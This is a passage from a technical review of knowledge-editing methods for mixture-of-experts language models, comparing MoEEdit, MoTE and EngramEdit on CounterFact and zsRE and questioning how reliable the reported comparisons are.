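| MoTE | 72.6 / 63.9 / 42.7 | 66.4 / 60.0 / 37.1 | 58.4 / 51.8 / 39.0 |

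On Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit's original CounterFact scores are about as good as AlphaEdit's on dense models, but MoEEdit's were measured after 1,000 edits and AlphaEdit's after 2,000. MoEEdit's zsRE scores are lower than AlphaEdit's on every model.

Higher specificity on zsRE does not always mean that an edit better preserves the model's original behaviour. Both papers define specificity as agreement with the model's original output, but an unedited model would then score 100%, so the reported figures evidently count correct answers instead. *EngramEdit* points out that such a score also rises when an edited model starts to correctly answer questions it used to get wrong. MoTE's 37.1% on GPT-OSS-20B is nine points above the unedited model's score, so it reflects a change in behaviour, perhaps because the edits taught the model to answer in the format of the test.

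### Weak generalization on GPT-OSS-20B

MoEEdit changed the answer for 95.9% of the edited CounterFact prompts in GPT-OSS-20B but for only 44.1% of the paraphrases. Fine-tuning reached 58.4% on paraphrases, which Gu, Wei and colleagues call a slight lead. However, even a ruined model would score about 50%, and fine-tuning's specificity was 55.7%, which suggests that damage to the model produced much of its higher paraphrase score. The three methods that kept specificity above 70% all did poorly on paraphrases: UnKE scored 44.4%, MoEEdit 44.1% (38.8% in the rerun) and MoTE 37.6%.

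Editing a single layer is probably not the cause. Gu, Wei and colleagues edited only layer 5 of this model, while Maksimov and colleagues list layers 3 to 5 for their rerun, which had lower generalization.

The weakness is also much smaller on zsRE, where MoEEdit reached 81.7% on edited questions and 68.4% on paraphrases. CounterFact paraphrases often put an unrelated sentence in front of the subject, while zsRE paraphrases mostly reword a short question. Only text before the subject can affect its key and routing, so the CounterFact paraphrases should disturb both more.

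If a prefix changes which experts the router chooses, part of the edit is lost. Losing one expert also matters more in GPT-OSS-20B, which uses half as many experts per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Comparing the experts chosen at the subject with and without the prefix would test this explanation, but neither paper reports that comparison.

### How far to trust the comparisons

When Maksimov and colleagues reran MoEEdit on Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same stated layers and solver settings, generalization was 7.6 points lower on CounterFact and 10.7 points lower on zsRE than its developers, Gu, Wei and colleagues, had reported. Maksimov and colleagues name the 2507 release of the model, which is later than the version the developers link to, and this could explain the difference. On CounterFact, MoTE's generalization is 3.9 points below MoEEdit's in the rerun and 11.5 points below it in the original,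 so how the two methods compare depends heavily on which result one uses.

The other rows for Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, including those for the unedited models, match to the second decimal in both papers. But Gu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B and layer 0 of GPT-OSS-20B, while Maksimov and colleagues say they fine-tuned layers 7 and 5. Maksimov and colleagues almost certainly copied the earlier numbers, so their paper does not independently confirm that the baselines are weak. Gu, Wei and colleagues also moved fine-tuning to layer 7 for the routing test, so the baselines' routing similarities and edit scores come from different edits.

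The baseline results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raise further doubts and need confirmation. With 1,000 edits, efficacy on CounterFact must be a multiple of 0.1%, but the unrounded figures for the four baselines are 84.75%, 85.93%, 56.42% and 87.84%. Averaging several runs could produce such values, though Maksimov and colleagues don't mention doing so. The baselines' routing similarities are also unusually close to those for GPT-OSS-20B. On untouched prompts in the late layers, all four are exactly 2.00 points higher for Qwen than for GPT-OSS-20B, even though the models have different numbers of experts.

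MoEEdit may also have had a disadvantage on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Because this model has twice as many experts as Qwen3-30B-A3B, Maksimov and colleagues cut the solver's passes over the experts from four to two. Gu, Wei and colleagues had recommended six to ten.

Both papers print a margin after each score, such as 80.70 ± 0.39. For CounterFact efficacy, these margins match the standard deviation of single yes-or-no outcomes, written as a fraction, rather than the error in the average score. For 1,000 edits, the 95% interval around 80.7% is about ±2.4 points, so a difference of a point or two between methods may be chance.

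### A rerun on a different model

*EngramEdit* (2026) provides the most independent check so far. It compares editing methods on LongCat-Flash-Lite, an MoE model that also looks up learned vectors for short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. The scores are for 2,000 edits in sequence:

| LongCat-Flash-Lite | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5 / 11.2 / 86.8 | 36.9 / 36.5 / 41.6 |
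| FT | 94.9 / 63.6 / 43.8 | 76.7 / 76.8 / 43.1 |
| FT-L | 15.3 / 12.5 / 83.3 | 58.0 / 54.4 / 45.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 61.1 / 27.5 / 51.1 | 70.9 / 64.7 / 46.8 |
| UnKE | 84.5 / 58.0 / 47.5 | 86.9 / 79.0 / 49.9 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 / 67.1 / 63.5 | 85.1 / 78.7 / 44.4 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 / 97.0 / 85.2 | 97.3 / 93.7 / 38.3 |

MoEEdit again changed the model's answer to almost every edited CounterFact prompt, but it lost 23 points of specificity, compared with 3.5 in the original test on Qwen3-30B-A3B. This test used twice as many edits and a different model, and either could explain the larger loss. Generalization was 32 points below efficacy on CounterFact but only 6 points below on zsRE, the same pattern as in GPT-OSS-20B.

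The baselines did far better on zsRE than in the earlier papers. UnKE matched MoEEdit, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 76.7%, although it had scored only 6.4% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. MoEEdit's 40-point lead over the best baseline on Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore doesn't show that gradient-based editing fails in MoE models in general. Unsuitable layers or learning rates may have caused some of the collapses.

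The EngramEdit method leaves the experts alone and changes the n-gram vectors. It first searches for a target vector at the last subject token, as ROME does, and then solves

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

The rows of A record which n-grams each wording of a fact uses, and B contains the missing changes. Λ penalises changes to n-grams that are short or common. This is again regularised least squares, but with an n-gram table in place of a down-projection, so it works only in models that have such a table. EngramEdit also wrote each fact under several generated wordings, which explains part of its lead on paraphrases.

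After edits from 3,000 cases, the model was also tested on questions that combine several facts. When it reasoned step by step, it answered nearly three times as many correctly with EngramEdit as with the best baseline. MoEEdit was one of the baselines, so its accuracy was at most slightly over a third of EngramEdit's. High efficacy on the edited prompt therefore did not mean that the model could reason well with the new facts.

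### MoTE's speed and the "naive" versions of MEMIT

MoTE's sixfold speed-up over MoEEdit on Qwen3-30B-A3B (77 seconds against 477 for 1,000 edits) excludes the time spent searching for target values, which is the same for both methods. If the search took two seconds per fact, for example, the totals would be 2,077 and 2,477 seconds, a saving of only 16%.

Maksimov and colleagues justify MoTE's shared structure by comparing it with two "naive" adaptations of MEMIT, which solve for the experts' changes directly:

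| CounterFact | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert at a time | 83.5 / 69.8 / 83.6 | 89.5 / 40.9 / 81.7 | 82.4 / 53.8 / 81.4 |
| Exact joint solution | 94.8 / 69.7 / 83.7 | 89.3 / 40.6 / 81.7 | 82.3 / 54.4 / 81.3 |
| MoTE | 97.0 / 82.6 / 79.6 | 94.6 / 37.6 / 81.9 | 89.2 / 68.4 / 75.3 |

Both use MoTE's shortcut of solving only for the last edited layer, so they are not faithful adaptations of MEMIT. Edits to layers 3 to 6 can also change which experts the router chooses in layer 7. Any method that solves for layer 7 first, including MoTE, can therefore write part of the edit into experts that are no longer active.

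MoTE made stronger edits than the naive versions in both Qwen models but preserved fewer neighbouring facts. In GPT-OSS-20B, its edits generalized slightly worse than theirs. These results only weakly support the claim that the naive versions fail because they don't account for what the experts have in common.

The better comparison would run the exact solution separately at each layer, which looks feasible. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, five solves at 82 seconds each should take at most about 410 seconds, still less than MoEEdit takes.

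Two of MoTE's ablations show that protecting ordinary keys matters. Without the null-space projection, all three scores were between 48% and 51% on every model, about the same as random choice. MoTE also uses the second moment of keys to compute the matrix that compresses them. Leaving out this step lowered efficacy on Qwen3-30B-A3B from 97.0% to 63.5%. ROME uses the same kind of information through C⁻¹, but neither paper tests C⁻¹ as an alternative to the projection.

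### Missing tests

As of October 2026, there seem to be no published results for single ROME edits in an MoE model. Every score above comes from at least 1,000 sequential edits, and ROME wrecks dense models too after that many. A single-edit test would show whether dividing one fact among the active experts works in an otherwise intact model, and how much editing one fact changes the routing. The update derived for a single fact would be enough to run this test.

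MEMIT is also missing from the baselines, except in naive versions. *EngramEdit* does not include ROME or MEMIT either, so MoEEdit's advantage over a simple extension of these methods is unknown.

The choice of layers needs testing as well. MoEEdit edits layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but Gu, Wei and colleagues report no layer sweep or tracing results to support this range. In the dense Qwen3-8B, tracing effects at the subject peaked between layers 8 and 14, so somewhat later layers might work better in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

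Gu, Wei and colleagues also did not measure general abilities or the quality of generated text, nor did Maksimov and colleagues. On LongCat-Flash-Lite, MoEEdit left fluency unchanged at about 545, and consistency with the new facts fell from 15.0 to 14.7. Successful edits to dense models usually raise consistency, but EngramEdit raised it only to 16.1 despite 97% generalization. The measure may therefore be insensitive on this model, and reading the generated text would be a more direct check.
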